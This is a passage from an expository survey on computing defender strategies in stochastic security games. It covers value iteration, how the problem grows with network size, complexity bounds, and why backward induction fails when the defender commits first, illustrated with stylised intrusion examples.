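An attacker at the start succeeds with probability 0.055 in three periods and 0.113 in four. The four-period value is calculated from the three-period row above it. An attacker who gets through the first layer has a 0.207 chance of success with three periods left, and one who fails has a 0.055 chance, whether or not the defender was watching. Under optimal play in the stage game, the attacker gets through with probability 0.38, so the four-period value is 0.055 + 0.38 × (0.207 − 0.055) = 0.113.

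At the start, eviction costs the attacker nothing, so the players always use the mixes of the last period there, 0.4 and 0.7. If the defender could never evict anyone, the same would hold in every state. Each entry of a stage game would then be the value of staying put plus the chance of success times the gain from moving up one layer. Adding a constant to every entry, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the best mixes. The attacker would get through with probability 0.38 in every period, and it needs at least three successes in four tries:

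$$4 \times 0.38^3 \times 0.62 + 0.38^4 = 0.157$$

Eviction therefore reduces the attacker's chance of success over four periods by more than a quarter. Over three periods it makes no difference, because the attacker must succeed on every attempt, and the probability of that is 0.38³ ≈ 0.055 with or without eviction.

The solution is a table that gives the defender's mixed strategy for each state and number of periods left. An attacker who knows this table still cannot do better than 0.113 over four periods. Computing it requires solving one small linear program per state and period, which is trivial with three layers but becomes the main difficulty with billions of states.

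### Games without a fixed end

Many campaigns have no deadline, so backward induction has no last period to start from. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) explains Shapley's solution by imagining the players at the far end of an infinite game. One solves that imaginary last period, then the one before it, and so on until the values stop changing. This method, called value iteration, repeats the same update, and each pass through all the states is a sweep. After $n$ sweeps starting from values of zero, the values are those of a game that stops after $n$ periods.

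Value iteration works because the update is a contraction, which brings any two sets of values closer together. Suppose two initial guesses at the state values differ by at most 1 in any state. Each entry in a stage game's table includes the average value of the next state multiplied by $\gamma$, so the two guesses produce corresponding entries that differ by at most $\gamma$. The values of two zero-sum tables differ by no more than the largest difference between their corresponding entries, because a player can use its mixed strategy from one table in the other and lose at most that difference. The two sets of values therefore differ by at most $\gamma$ after one sweep and $\gamma^n$ after $n$ sweeps. They converge to the same values, which are the only ones that a further sweep would leave unchanged.

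If one of the two starts from the true values, the same argument bounds the error of the other. To guarantee that this error shrinks a thousandfold, the number of sweeps $n$ must satisfy $\gamma^n \le 0.001$. This means $n \ge \ln 1000 / (-\ln \gamma)$, which requires 66 sweeps at a discount factor of 0.9 and 688 at 0.99.

The discount factor depends on the length of a period. If a modeller switches from daily periods with $\gamma = 0.9$ to hourly periods and still discounts tomorrow's losses by the same amount, $\gamma$ becomes about 0.9956 and the number of sweeps rises from 66 to 1,574. The number of sweeps therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of periods per day, even if the states stay the same.

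Shapley's model uses a chance of stopping instead of a discount factor. Every pair of actions in every state ends the game with probability at least $\sigma > 0$, and $1 - \sigma$ takes the place of $\gamma$ (Kalogiannis 2021, *Shapley's Stochastic Games*). If no single payoff is larger than $M$, the payoffs after the first $t$ periods are worth at most $(1-\sigma)^t M/\sigma$ in total. In a network, $\sigma$ might be the chance that the intruder gives up or that an outside event, such as a planned server replacement, ends the campaign. Without discounting or a chance of stopping, the argument fails.

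Suppose the layered game has no deadline but ends after each period with probability 0.1, so that $\gamma = 0.9$. The sweeps converge to success chances of about 0.31 from the start, 0.40 after one layer and 0.61 after two. The defender's mix now depends only on the state, not on the period. The defender watches route 1 with probability 0.70 at the start, 0.63 after one layer and 0.61 after two.

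The true values are unknown, so the solver needs a stopping rule. If the last sweep changed no value by more than $\delta$, all later sweeps together can change any value by at most $\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $99\delta$, so values that seem to have settled may still be far off. McCarthy and colleagues stop when the change is at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. The values are then within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true ones, and neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating from the strategies found. By their bound, a game with losses of at most 1 per period needs at most 94 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,444 at $\gamma = 0.99$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

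A single linear program is a simpler way to solve the whole game when there is only one player, but it generally doesn't work with two. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) explains that a stage game is a linear program when the future values are fixed. In an endless game the future values are also unknown, so the constraints multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values and are no longer linear.

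An example from Renault's tutorial shows the difficulty. In security terms, the defender has one deep inspection to use, and in each period the intruder either lies low or strikes. The intruder loses if it strikes during the inspection. It wins 1 if it strikes at any other time or if the defender inspects while it is lying low. If both wait, they play again, with later wins discounted by $\gamma$. The value of this game is $1/(1+\sqrt{1-\gamma})$, about 0.76 at $\gamma = 0.9$. That value is irrational although every number in the game is rational. A linear program with rational inputs always has a rational optimum, so it cannot give this value exactly. Value iteration can approximate it to any precision but never reaches it.

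Policy iteration is a faster method for zero-sum games. It calculates the long-run value of the current strategies before revising them, so it needs fewer rounds. Versions that speed it up further may not always reach the solution, though. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) contradicts the published proof that one of them does. The paper proposes a repaired version, which was several orders of magnitude faster than other convergent methods in its tests.

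### General-sum games

When the payoffs are general-sum, each player has its own table in every stage game, and the stage game no longer has a single value. Farina describes the usual replacement. With $t$ periods left, one builds each player's table from that player's payoffs and continuation values, computes a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and records each player's expected payoff. With a fixed end, the resulting strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. A modeller can also solve each stage as a leader-follower game, which raises its own problems.

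A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but they all give the same value, so it doesn't matter which one the solver finds. A general-sum stage game may have equilibria with very different payoffs. Take a ransomware campaign that ends in a negotiation. The defender makes a low or a high offer, and the attacker either settles for little or insists on a lot. These are invented payoffs, with the defender's first:

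| | Attacker settles for little | Attacker insists on a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender offers little** | −2, 2 | −10, 0 |
| **Defender offers a lot** | −4, 4 | −6, 6 |

There are two equilibria in fixed actions. In one, the defender offers little and the attacker settles for it. In the other, the defender offers a lot and the attacker insists on it. (There is also a mixed one, which costs the defender about 4.7.)

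Now suppose that one period earlier, the defender can either rebuild the affected systems at a cost of 4, which ends the campaign, or let the campaign continue. If it expects the cheap settlement, continuing costs 2, so it should let the campaign continue. If it expects the expensive one, continuing costs 6, so it should rebuild. Backward induction supports both plans and gives no way to choose between them. If the two sides expect different equilibria, the defender may let the campaign continue, offer little to an attacker who insists on a lot, and lose 10.

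A solver therefore needs a rule for choosing among the equilibria in each state. *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (2013) calls such a rule a Nash selection function and notes that the number of equilibria of the whole game can grow exponentially with the number of states, since each state adds its own choice. Two equilibria in each of twenty states give over a million combinations. Any selection function is consistent with equilibrium play, but different ones may give the defender opposite advice. Solving the game under several rules would at least show whether the advice depends on the rule.

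The choice of equilibrium also breaks the contraction property. In the negotiation, the payoffs add up to zero in both fixed-action equilibria, so a solver that always picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff could switch from one to the other after a change of 0.01 in a single entry. The defender's value would then jump by 4, whereas in a zero-sum game the same change could move it by at most 0.01. Ozdaglar and colleagues conclude that Shapley's iteration has no counterpart for general-sum games without a fixed end.

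Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, but value iteration may fail to find one. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) constructs games in which the variants of value iteration that existed then cannot find one.

This can happen in games where the players take turns. Only one player has a choice in each state, so value iteration picks that player's best action. But in some of these games, a player must mix in every stationary equilibrium. The right proportions keep the other player indifferent in some other state, so they depend on that player's payoffs, which the update does not use to choose an action. The alternating-move model of Laszka and colleagues has the same turn-taking form, so value iteration may not converge if a modeller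 gives it general-sum payoffs and no deadline. Lye and Wing's nonlinear program avoided the problem by solving for all states together.

Value iteration may cycle through a set of strategies instead of converging. Zinkevich and colleagues show that in a class of games where value iteration finds no stationary equilibrium, the cycle is an equilibrium, which they call cyclic. The players follow a repeating schedule, and neither gains by leaving it. A defender could in principle follow such a schedule, but only if the attacker knew the defender's current point in the cycle and expected the cycle to continue.

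Another option is to solve each stage game for a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends to each player its own, and neither gains by disobeying. Linear programs can find these equilibria even when the payoffs are general-sum. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) uses backward induction in this way for games with a fixed end, and chooses in each state an equilibrium in which a player expects nearly the same payoff whichever action the mediator recommends. This suits players who can agree on a mediator, such as two security teams in the same company, but an intruder and a defender have no such mediator.

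## How fast does the cost of backward induction grow?

Backward induction solves one stage game for every state in every period. The number of arithmetic steps is therefore about

$$T \cdot |S| \cdot \bigl(|A_D| \cdot |A_A| \cdot k + L\bigr)$$

where $T$ is the number of periods, $|S|$ the number of states, and $|A_D|$ and $|A_A|$ the numbers of actions the defender and the attacker have. Each pair of actions can lead to $k$ different states, and $L$ is the cost of one linear program. The product in the brackets is the work of filling in the stage game's table, because each entry averages the values of $k$ next states. In a game without a fixed end, $T$ is the number of sweeps.

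In the three-layer example, each period has three stage games. Each game has four action pairs, and each pair has two possible next states. Solving a period takes 24 multiplications to fill in the tables and then three tiny linear programs.

The size of $k$ depends on how much can change at once. If any state can follow any other, $k$ equals $|S|$ and the cost grows with the square of the number of states. *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* gives this rate for its version of the method. In a network, a single exploit usually changes one machine, so $k$ is often 2 or 3. But if an intruder attacks ten machines in the same period and each attack may succeed or fail, $k$ is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

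With $k$ fixed, doubling the number of periods or states doubles the amount of computation, and a linear program takes time polynomial in the number of actions. Backward induction becomes slow because the number of states and actions grows quickly as the modeller adds machines to the network.

### States

A model that records only the attacker's depth takes little computation to solve. Each further layer adds one state, so a chain of 100 layers has 100 stage games per period. If each game takes a millisecond to solve, a year of daily periods takes about 37 seconds. An attacker needs at least one period per layer, so a modeller who lengthens the chain will probably lengthen the horizon too, but the solving time then grows only with the square of the number of layers.

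Tracking hosts, credentials and defenses together takes much more computation. Suppose a modeller records three yes-or-no facts about each of ten machines: whether the intruder controls it, whether the intruder has a password for it, and whether its monitoring software is running. Each machine then has eight possible conditions, and the network has $8^{10}$ states, about a billion. Describing each machine separately would take only 80 conditions, but the machines depend on each other, so the solver needs a value for every combination.

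Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition*, build a model of this kind for an organization whose services run on virtual machines, or nodes, in separate network zones. The state of a node consists of its zone and two yes-or-no variables, whether the attacker has discovered the node and whether the attacker has compromised it. With $Z$ zones and $n$ nodes, the number of states is

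$$|S| = (Z \times 2 \times 2)^n$$

With ten zones, a node has 40 possible states. Five nodes have $40^5$, or about $10^8$, possible states, and ten nodes have about $10^{16}$. Storing one eight-byte value per state takes 0.8 gigabytes for five nodes and 84 petabytes for ten.

Some of these states can never occur, because in this model the attacker must discover a node before compromising it. Only three of the four attack conditions are possible, so each node has 30 states. That cuts the total for ten nodes by a factor of about 18, to $6 \times 10^{14}$. Each extra node still multiplies the total by 30, compared with 40 before.

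Hammar and Stadler plot this growth against the number of nodes, assuming ten zones, ten actions per node for each player, and 100 possible observations per node, such as different numbers of security alerts. Their three curves show the number of states ($40^n$), observations ($100^n$) and actions for one player ($10^n$), calculated from these formulas rather than from solver timings. At ten nodes the curves reach about $10^{16}$, $10^{20}$ and $10^{10}$. The observations matter only when a player cannot see the true state, which adds a separate cost. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) includes the same figure and calls the growth the curse of dimensionality, a term that goes back to Richard Bellman in 1957.

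Forty states per node is modest. The state in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) covers each device's configuration, vulnerabilities and their exploitability, compromise status, privileges, ownership and deployed defenses. If each of these seven items were just yes or no, a device would have 128 possible states, a network of five devices would have about 34 billion, and a network of ten would have about $10^{21}$.

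### Joint actions

In Hammar and Stadler's model, each player chooses an action on every node in every period. The defender can move a node to another zone, block or redirect its traffic, shut it down, revoke access to it, or leave it alone. With ten actions per node, a player has $10^5$ combined actions on five nodes. The stage game's table has a row for each attacker combination and a column for each defender combination, so it has $10^{10}$ entries. Each of the $10^8$ states has its own table of this size.

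One sweep over five nodes therefore requires about $10^{18}$ entries. A computer that fills in a billion entries per second would need 32 years, and it would then have to solve $10^8$ linear programs with 100,000 variables each. The solution would also be hard to store, because the defender's mixed strategy may need up to 100,000 probabilities per state, or about 80 terabytes for a single period.

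In this example the joint actions grow faster than the states. Each extra node multiplies the states by 40 and the joint actions by 100, so it multiplies the table entries by 4,000. Even a computer a thousand times faster could not solve a game with one more node in the same time.

Most small examples avoid the explosion in joint actions by letting each player act in only one place per period. In *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025), the network has three assets, each either compromised or not, which gives eight states. In each period a player attacks or defends one asset or does nothing, so each player has four actions and a sweep fills in only 8 × 16 = 128 entries. With twenty assets and the same rule, each player would have 21 actions and each table only 441 entries. But the number of states doubles with each added asset, so there would be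 about a million states, and a sweep would need about a million linear programs.

The same trick could be applied to Hammar and Stadler's model. If each player could act on only one of the five nodes per period, it would have 46 actions (nine on each node, plus doing nothing), and each table would have 2,116 entries instead of ten billion. The modeller would make the periods five times shorter so that a player could do as much in a day as before. This avoids the exponential growth in joint actions by lengthening the horizon, and computation grows only linearly with the horizon. But it also changes the game, because each side can now react between moves that used to be simultaneous. For example, a defender can no longer cut off five machines at once before the intruder notices.

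Another option is to prove that some actions are never worth considering. McCarthy and colleagues could solve only very small instances of their military campaign game with its original states and actions. They then used properties of the game to reduce the number of both. For two larger campaigns, they removed 90% of each player's actions in each state, which left a table 1% of the original size.

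### How large the games get in practice

A formula for the number of states gives an upper limit, because many of the combinations it counts cannot occur. To see how large the games become in practice, Khakpour and Parker (2022), in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, generated them automatically. Their program scans a network for vulnerabilities, builds an attack graph, and converts the graph into a game in which the players take turns. The state lists the capabilities the attacker has gained, such as running code on a particular server, and the defender's own variables. PRISM-games, a general-purpose tool, then solves the game.

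Their first example is a network with four servers. The attacker wants to knock out one of them, and the attack graph has 50 nodes, 18 of which are attack steps. The attacker has 14 types of action. Khakpour and Parker varied how many of these types give the defender a turn to respond:

| Attacker action types that trigger a response | States | Transitions | Best guaranteed chance of blocking the attack | Lowest cost to the defender (tax system) |
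|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,600 | 47,000 | 0.31 | 732 |
| 4 | 47,000 | 121,000 | 0.67 | 277 |
| 6 | 97,000 | 242,000 | 0.68 | 205 |

The cost column combines the cost of the defenses and the damage from the attack, for a version of the network that runs a tax system. Each increase in the number of types gives the defender more chances to respond and makes the game at least twice as large. Going from two to four types is clearly worth the larger game. Going from four to six still lowers the cost by a quarter, but hardly changes the chance of blocking the attack.

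If each of the 18 attack steps gives the attacker one capability, there are 262,144 possible sets of capabilities, before counting any of the defender's variables. Even the largest of the three games has fewer states than that. An attacker usually cannot have a capability without the earlier ones that lead to it, so most sets never occur.

They then ran about 1,241 experiments on a real network of sixteen hosts with 155 types of vulnerability. On an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, solution times ranged from a few milliseconds to about 120 seconds for a game with 1.4 million states. When they combined the larger attack graphs with many defenses, they met what they call state explosion. They conclude that the approach can handle a real network in reasonable time but may not scale to large networks with dozens of vulnerabilities.

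The number of vulnerabilities is only a rough guide to the cost. Khakpour and Parker also report analysing a network with about 53 vulnerabilities in under a second. The cost depends on how many of them an attacker can chain together. A bigger network can even give a smaller game if a few severe vulnerabilities lead to the goal in a couple of steps.

These games also take much less computation to solve than those in the previous section, because the solver needs no linear programs when players alternate moves. If both players moved at once, a game with 1.4 million states would need 1.4 million linear programs per sweep, which would take 23 minutes at a millisecond each. We can therefore infer little from the 120 seconds about games with simultaneous moves.

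The number of states can be prohibitive even when nobody makes decisions during the game. *Farsighted Risk Mitigation of Lateral Movement Using Dynamic Cognitive Honeypots* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) studies an intruder who spreads over the ordinary connections that appear at random in each period between users' computers and servers. The intruder keeps every machine it takes and tries every connection it can. The defender turns idle machines into honeypots, traps that legitimate users have no reason to contact, at random in proportions it fixes in advance. Neither side's behaviour depends on the state, so there are no stage games to solve. The defender only needs the probability that the intruder reaches a target machine within a given number of periods.

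Computing that probability still requires averaging over everything that can happen in a period. For every machine other than the intruder's starting point and the target, the intruder may take it, fail to take it, or find no connection to it. With $N$ machines in total, there are $3^{N-2}$ combinations, which is 27 for five machines and about 390 million for twenty. For each combination, the defender needs the probability of success from the set of machines the intruder then holds.

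Huang and Zhu call this the curse of multiple attack paths. The intruder's chances from each machine can't be calculated separately and then combined, because the routes from two machines may share a link. Huang and Zhu instead bound the chance of success from a set of machines. It is at least the chance from the best single machine and at most the sum of the chances from all of them. For two machines with a chance of 0.3 each, the range is 0.3 to 0.6, which is wide if the defender has to decide whether a honeypot is worth its cost.

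With these bounds, the defender needs one probability per machine instead of one per set of machines. But computing the bounds still requires summing over all $3^{N-2}$ combinations, so they remove only part of the exponential computation. Huang and Zhu derive the growth from the formulas and give no running times.

Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) timed a solver in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*. In their game, the defender decides in advance how long each attempt to break a control, such as a login page or firewall, will take the attacker. The attacker tries one exposed control at a time and can switch between them at any time. Each control locks the attacker out after a certain number of failures, so the state includes the number of failures at every exposed control.

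The number of combinations of these failure counts grows quickly. One of the test networks, based on an attack on a password-protected file, has only 11 controls but allows 10,000 attempts in total, or about 900 per control. Three such controls exposed at the same time have about 750 million combinations. Joint actions don't contribute to this growth, because the defender has already moved and the attacker picks one control at a time.

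Tan and colleagues gave a standard solver for Markov decision processes 15 minutes per network, and it did not finish on any of them. Their own method, which relies on the special structure of these graphs, took less than 15 seconds on each. They used exhaustive backward induction only on small networks, to check that their method gave the right answers.

### The horizon

In theory, the horizon can make the problem hard even when there are few states and only one player. Its effect seems small next to that of the states and joint actions because doubling the number of periods only doubles the solving time.

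*On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) studies Markov decision processes with a fixed number of periods. It proves that deciding whether a given action is an optimal first move is EXPTIME-complete when the number of periods is written in binary. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of the input, and an EXPTIME-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Some problems in EXPTIME provably cannot be solved in polynomial time, so this one can't be either.

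The result depends on writing the horizon in binary. A horizon of a million periods takes only 20 binary digits to write down, and each additional digit doubles the horizon. Backward induction goes through the periods one by one, so its running time is exponential in the number of digits. The theorem rules out a shortcut that is fast for every Markov decision process, such as one that skips most of the periods the way repeated squaring skips most of the multiplications when computing a large power of a number.

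The result also applies to stochastic games, since a Markov decision process is a stochastic game with one player. It holds even for a simple objective such as maximizing the chance of reaching a target before a deadline, which is the intruder's goal in the three-layer example.

Exact arithmetic adds another difficulty, because a value that halves in every period needs one more binary digit each time and can have a million digits after a million periods. Practical solvers round their numbers, but the theorem concerns the exactly optimal action, and the values of two actions may differ only in a digit far too small to matter to a defender.

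The theorem does not matter in practice for short campaigns. Balaji and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, who showed that the problem is P-complete if the number of periods is at most polynomial in the size of the model. It can then be solved in polynomial time, but adding processors probably cannot speed it up dramatically. In backward induction, many processors can share the states of one period, but they have to finish that period before they start on the one before it.

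A thirty-day campaign divided into hours has 720 periods. If there are 1,000 states and each stage game takes a millisecond to solve, backward induction takes 12 minutes. A year-long campaign with one-minute periods would take six days to solve, which is slow but feasible. A horizon that takes 100 binary digits to write has about $10^{30}$ periods, and even if each lasted a microsecond, the campaign would last longer than the age of the universe.

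Balaji and colleagues assume that the input lists every state of the model, but a network is usually described by its nodes and a rule that generates the states. In Hammar and Stadler's model, a description of ten nodes fits on one page and generates $10^{16}$ states. A short list of nodes can stand for an enormous number of states, just as a short binary number can stand for an enormous number of periods. However, real campaigns last only hundreds or thousands of periods, while many real networks have far more than ten nodes.

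## Does backward induction still work when the defender commits first?

At each period, backward induction treats all later play as settled, but a defender who commits in advance uses its later play to influence what the intruder does earlier. The difference doesn't matter in zero-sum games, because commitment has no value in them. In general-sum games, backward induction can give the defender a much worse policy than one it could have committed to, and sometimes it gives no policy at all.

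### Three kinds of commitment

A defender can commit to a policy that depends on the whole history of play, such as "report the intruder to the police if it has ever deleted anything", or to a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state. It can also commit one period at a time, announcing its mixed strategy for the current state, waiting for the intruder's response, and deciding again in the next state.

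When the defender commits one period at a time, the result is the feedback Stackelberg solution. *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) credits the idea to Simaan and Cruz, who defined it by solving a one-shot Stackelberg game at each stage, from the last to the first. Backward induction over these stage games therefore computes the solution by definition. A defender who can commit for longer may do better.

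*Stackelberg stopping games* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) shows why backward induction can fail when the leader commits first, using a sponsor who funds a project and a developer who can withdraw from it. The payoffs here are invented but fit the paper's conditions. If the developer withdraws at date 0, the sponsor gets 0 and the developer gets 1. If the sponsor ends the project at date 1, the sponsor gets 3 and the developer gets 0. If the project runs to date 2, each gets 2. When the sponsor commits to continuing until date 2, the developer stays and the sponsor gets 2. But at date 1 the sponsor would rather stop and take 3. Backward induction assumes the sponsor will do this, so the developer expects to be dropped and withdraws at date 0, leaving the sponsor with 0.

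Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan at the start is no longer the best once the other side has acted on it. The feedback solution is the plan that the leader never wants to revise. It suits an incident response team that reconsiders its options every morning and cannot bind itself to earlier announcements, but not a company that can commit in advance, for example through an insurance contract that forbids ransom payments.

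### A theorem withdrawn

A solver cannot always ignore history, because some discounted games with a leader and a follower have no strong Stackelberg equilibrium in which both policies are stationary. Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) originally published a theorem in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* that such an equilibrium always exists. In a corrected version, they mark the theorem as false and present a counterexample that Vincent Conitzer had sent them.

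The counterexample has three states, and play moves from state 1 to state 2 to state 3 regardless of what the players do. It can be read as an intrusion. In state 1, an intruder who is already inside either wipes the backups, gaining 1 while the defender loses 100, or leaves them alone. In state 2, the defender holds evidence of the intruder's identity and may give it to the police, in which case the intruder loses 100 and the defender loses nothing. The game ends in state 3. The discount factor is 0.99.

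A stationary policy can only set a single probability $q$ of reporting the intruder in state 2, because state 2 does not record what happened to the backups. The intruder then expects a payoff of $1 - 99q$ if it wipes the backups and $-99q$ if it doesn't. Wiping is better by 1 for every $q$, so the intruder wipes the backups and the defender loses 100.

A policy with memory reports the intruder only if the intruder has wiped the backups. Wiping them then brings the intruder 1 − 99 = −98 and leaving them alone brings 0, so the intruder leaves them alone and the defender loses nothing. Reporting with a probability just above 1 in 99 is enough to deter the intruder. The loss from using a policy without memory is unbounded, because the same argument holds however much the backups are worth to the defender. The threat works only if the defender can tell whether the backups were wiped and the intruder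 knows this.

Vorobeychik and Singh write that their proof failed because it assumed that a single policy is best for the leader from every state, and because it relied on backward induction although the leader's choices in different periods depend on each other. Stationary Nash equilibria always exist in discounted games, but the proof uses the fact that each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. A leader's policy need not be a best response to any follower strategy. For example, a defender who has promised leniency might prefer to report the intruder anyway once the backups are safe.

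A natural repair is to add the missing fact to the state, so that "backups wiped" and "backups intact" become different states. A stationary policy can then make the threat. Backward induction still may not. Suppose that reporting the intruder costs the defender 1 in legal fees. After a wipe the damage is done, so a defender who decides afresh saves the fee, and the intruder, who foresees this, wipes the backups. The defender's payoffs are:

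| Kind of commitment | State does not record the wipe | State records the wipe |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that may depend on the whole history | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary policy | −100 | 0 |
| Period by period (backward induction) | −100 | −100 |

Experiments show both problems separately. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) compares solvers for different kinds of commitment on five small games. In one, the centipede game, two players take turns either ending the game and taking the larger share of a growing pot or letting the pot grow. With six periods, backward induction gave the leader 1, while policies that depend only on the state gave 4.67, the same as policies with memory. Memory was essential in another game, taken from Vorobeychik and Singh, where over six periods the leader got 0 with memory and −2,000 with either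 a policy that depends only on the state or backward induction. All these methods gave the same value in the other three games.

Dibangoye and colleagues also show how to make recursion work again. Their method replaces the state of the game with a credible set, which contains one probability distribution over past play for each way the follower might have behaved under the leader's policy so far. The current set and the leader's next rule determine the next set. The method assigns payoffs only once the leader's policy is complete, because the follower's optimal behaviour cannot be determined earlier. Ordinary backward induction over these sets gives the true value of commitment.

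The drawback is that each state is a set of distributions, which the solver can only sample. On a patrolling game with six periods, the solver took 66 seconds to reach the value that ordinary backward induction reached in 0.14 seconds.

Zhang and Zhou add less to the state, only the payoff the leader has promised the follower from now on. In the backup example, the defender would enter the second period having promised the intruder −100 after a wipe and 0 otherwise, and could choose only among actions that deliver the promised payoff. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021) builds history-dependent commitments in a similar way, from the set of outcomes the leader can guarantee.

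### When the recursion has no answer or the wrong one

Value iteration looks for a fixed point, a set of values that another sweep would leave unchanged. Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, show that the fixed point and the best stationary commitment can each fail to exist, and that they can differ when both exist.

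Their main example has two states and no security story, but one fits it. An intruder sits in a mail server. The defender can leave the server running or shut it down, and the intruder can stay or move on to a honeypot, from which it never returns. A shutdown drives the intruder into the honeypot whatever it chose. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first:

| | Intruder stays | Intruder moves on |
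|---|---|---|
| **Server left running** | 0, 1 (intruder still in the mail server) | 1, 1 |
| **Server shut down** | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

Once the intruder is in the honeypot, the defender can either keep it empty, which gives the defender 2 per period and the intruder 0, or stock it with real data, which gives the defender −2 and the intruder 1. The defender wants the intruder to move on to the honeypot, but an intruder who expects it to be empty would rather stay where it is and earn 1 per period.

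Suppose the defender's discount factor is 1/4 and the intruder's is 1/2. The defender can commit to shutting the server down with probability 1/3 in every period. The intruder then earns nothing on average by staying, the same as in an empty honeypot, so it moves on at once if ties are broken in the defender's favor. The defender gets an average of 0 in this period and 2 in every later one, which is worth 2/3 today.

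Value iteration does not find this policy. A shutdown in the current period hurts the intruder equally whether it chose to stay or to move on, so the risk of one cannot influence that choice. Only the risk of later shutdowns can, but the recursion holds later play fixed. It converges to leaving the server running while the intruder stays forever, which gives the defender 0.

What happens for other discount factors of the defender is as follows:

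| Defender's discount factor | Stationary policy that is best from both states | Fixed point of the recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/5 | does not exist | exists |
| Between 1/5 and 1/3 | exists | exists, but gives the defender less |
| Above 1/3 | exists | does not exist |

Above 1/3, the defender cares enough about the honeypot to shut the server down if the intruder would otherwise stay. But an intruder who expects a shutdown in the next period moves on now, so the defender doesn't need to shut the server down now. Without the shutdown, the intruder has a reason to stay again, and value iteration repeats this cycle forever.

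When the discount factor is below 1/5, the defender does best to lure the intruder out of the mail server by promising to put real data in the honeypot. At a discount factor of 1/8, this promise is worth 0.71 to the defender, while threatening shutdowns is worth 0.29. But if the intruder starts in the honeypot, the defender does best to keep it empty, so no single stationary policy is best from both states.

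Value iteration may also fail to converge to a fixed point that exists. In another of their two-state games, the fixed point is the best stationary commitment, but value iteration starting from zero does not converge to it. In a further game, all the methods they tried agreed, although none of their theorems guaranteed this. Convergence alone therefore doesn't establish whether the resulting policy is the best commitment.

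Kudo and Akimoto (2024), in *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, work out what a fixed point does optimise. The follower's strategy there is a true best response to the leader's policy, so the value the solver reports for that policy is correct. But the solver compares this policy with alternatives by assuming that the follower's future value is the same under all of them. In the mail server example, it evaluates a policy of regular shutdowns against an intruder who still believes that staying is worth 2. It rejects the policy because that intruder would stay, although a real one would leave.

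### No policy that is best from every start

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is best from every state, so the problem can be solved one state at a time. Kudo and Akimoto describe a game in which a leader has no such policy. In a version with two servers, the defender earns 1 in each period in which the intruder stays where it is, perhaps because staff can then watch it. The intruder earns a small amount $x$ each time it moves to the other server. On either server, the defender can use a harsh response that forces the intruder to the other server. The intruder then loses $y$ and the defender earns nothing.

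If the defender is lenient on both servers, the intruder moves back and forth, collects $x$ each time, and the defender gets nothing. If the defender is harsh on server 2 and lenient on server 1, an intruder on server 1 gets 0 by staying. By moving, it gains $x$ now and loses $y$ in the next period, so it stays if the discounted loss $\gamma y$ is larger than $x$. In that case, with a discount factor of 0.9, the defender gets 10 if the intruder starts on server 1. If the intruder starts on server 2, the defender has to drive it out first and gets 9. Being harsh on server 1 instead gives the defender 9 if the intruder starts on server 1 and 10 if it starts on server 2.

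If a campaign's starting point is known, the defender can choose the better of the two policies. But the solver can no longer improve the policy in one state without accounting for what happens in the others.

Kudo and Akimoto therefore aim for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy gives the leader more from some state without giving it less from another. Their algorithm starts from any stationary policy and computes its value against the follower's best response. It then looks for a new policy that the leader could use for one period, before collecting the old values, without doing worse from any state. In this comparison, the follower plays its best response to the whole new policy. They prove that adopting such a policy permanently never lowers the leader's value from any state, and that the values converge as the algorithm repeats this step.

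The limit is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal only if the leader's discount factor $\gamma$ is 0, so that it cares only about the current period. Otherwise, another policy may improve on the limit from every state, but its smallest gain across states is at most $\gamma$ times its largest. At $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, another policy could be better by 10 from one state and by 9 from all the others. Each step also requires a search over whole policies instead of one state at a time, and the leader must be able to compute the follower's best response.

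### Where the recursion is safe

In a zero-sum game the recursion gives the best commitment, since Shapley's value is the same whoever commits first. It also does so in what Vorobeychik and Singh call a team game, where both players have identical payoffs and discount factors. One can treat the players as a single decision maker who picks both actions, solve the resulting Markov decision process, and give each player its half of the solution. This fits two groups of defenders better than a defender and an intruder.

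The recursion also works against a short-sighted follower, who maximises only its payoff in the current period. Promises and threats about later periods can't influence such a follower, so the leader loses nothing by choosing its strategy anew in each period. An opportunistic criminal who takes whatever is available comes close to this description, unlike the patient, skilled intruders that multi-stage models usually describe.

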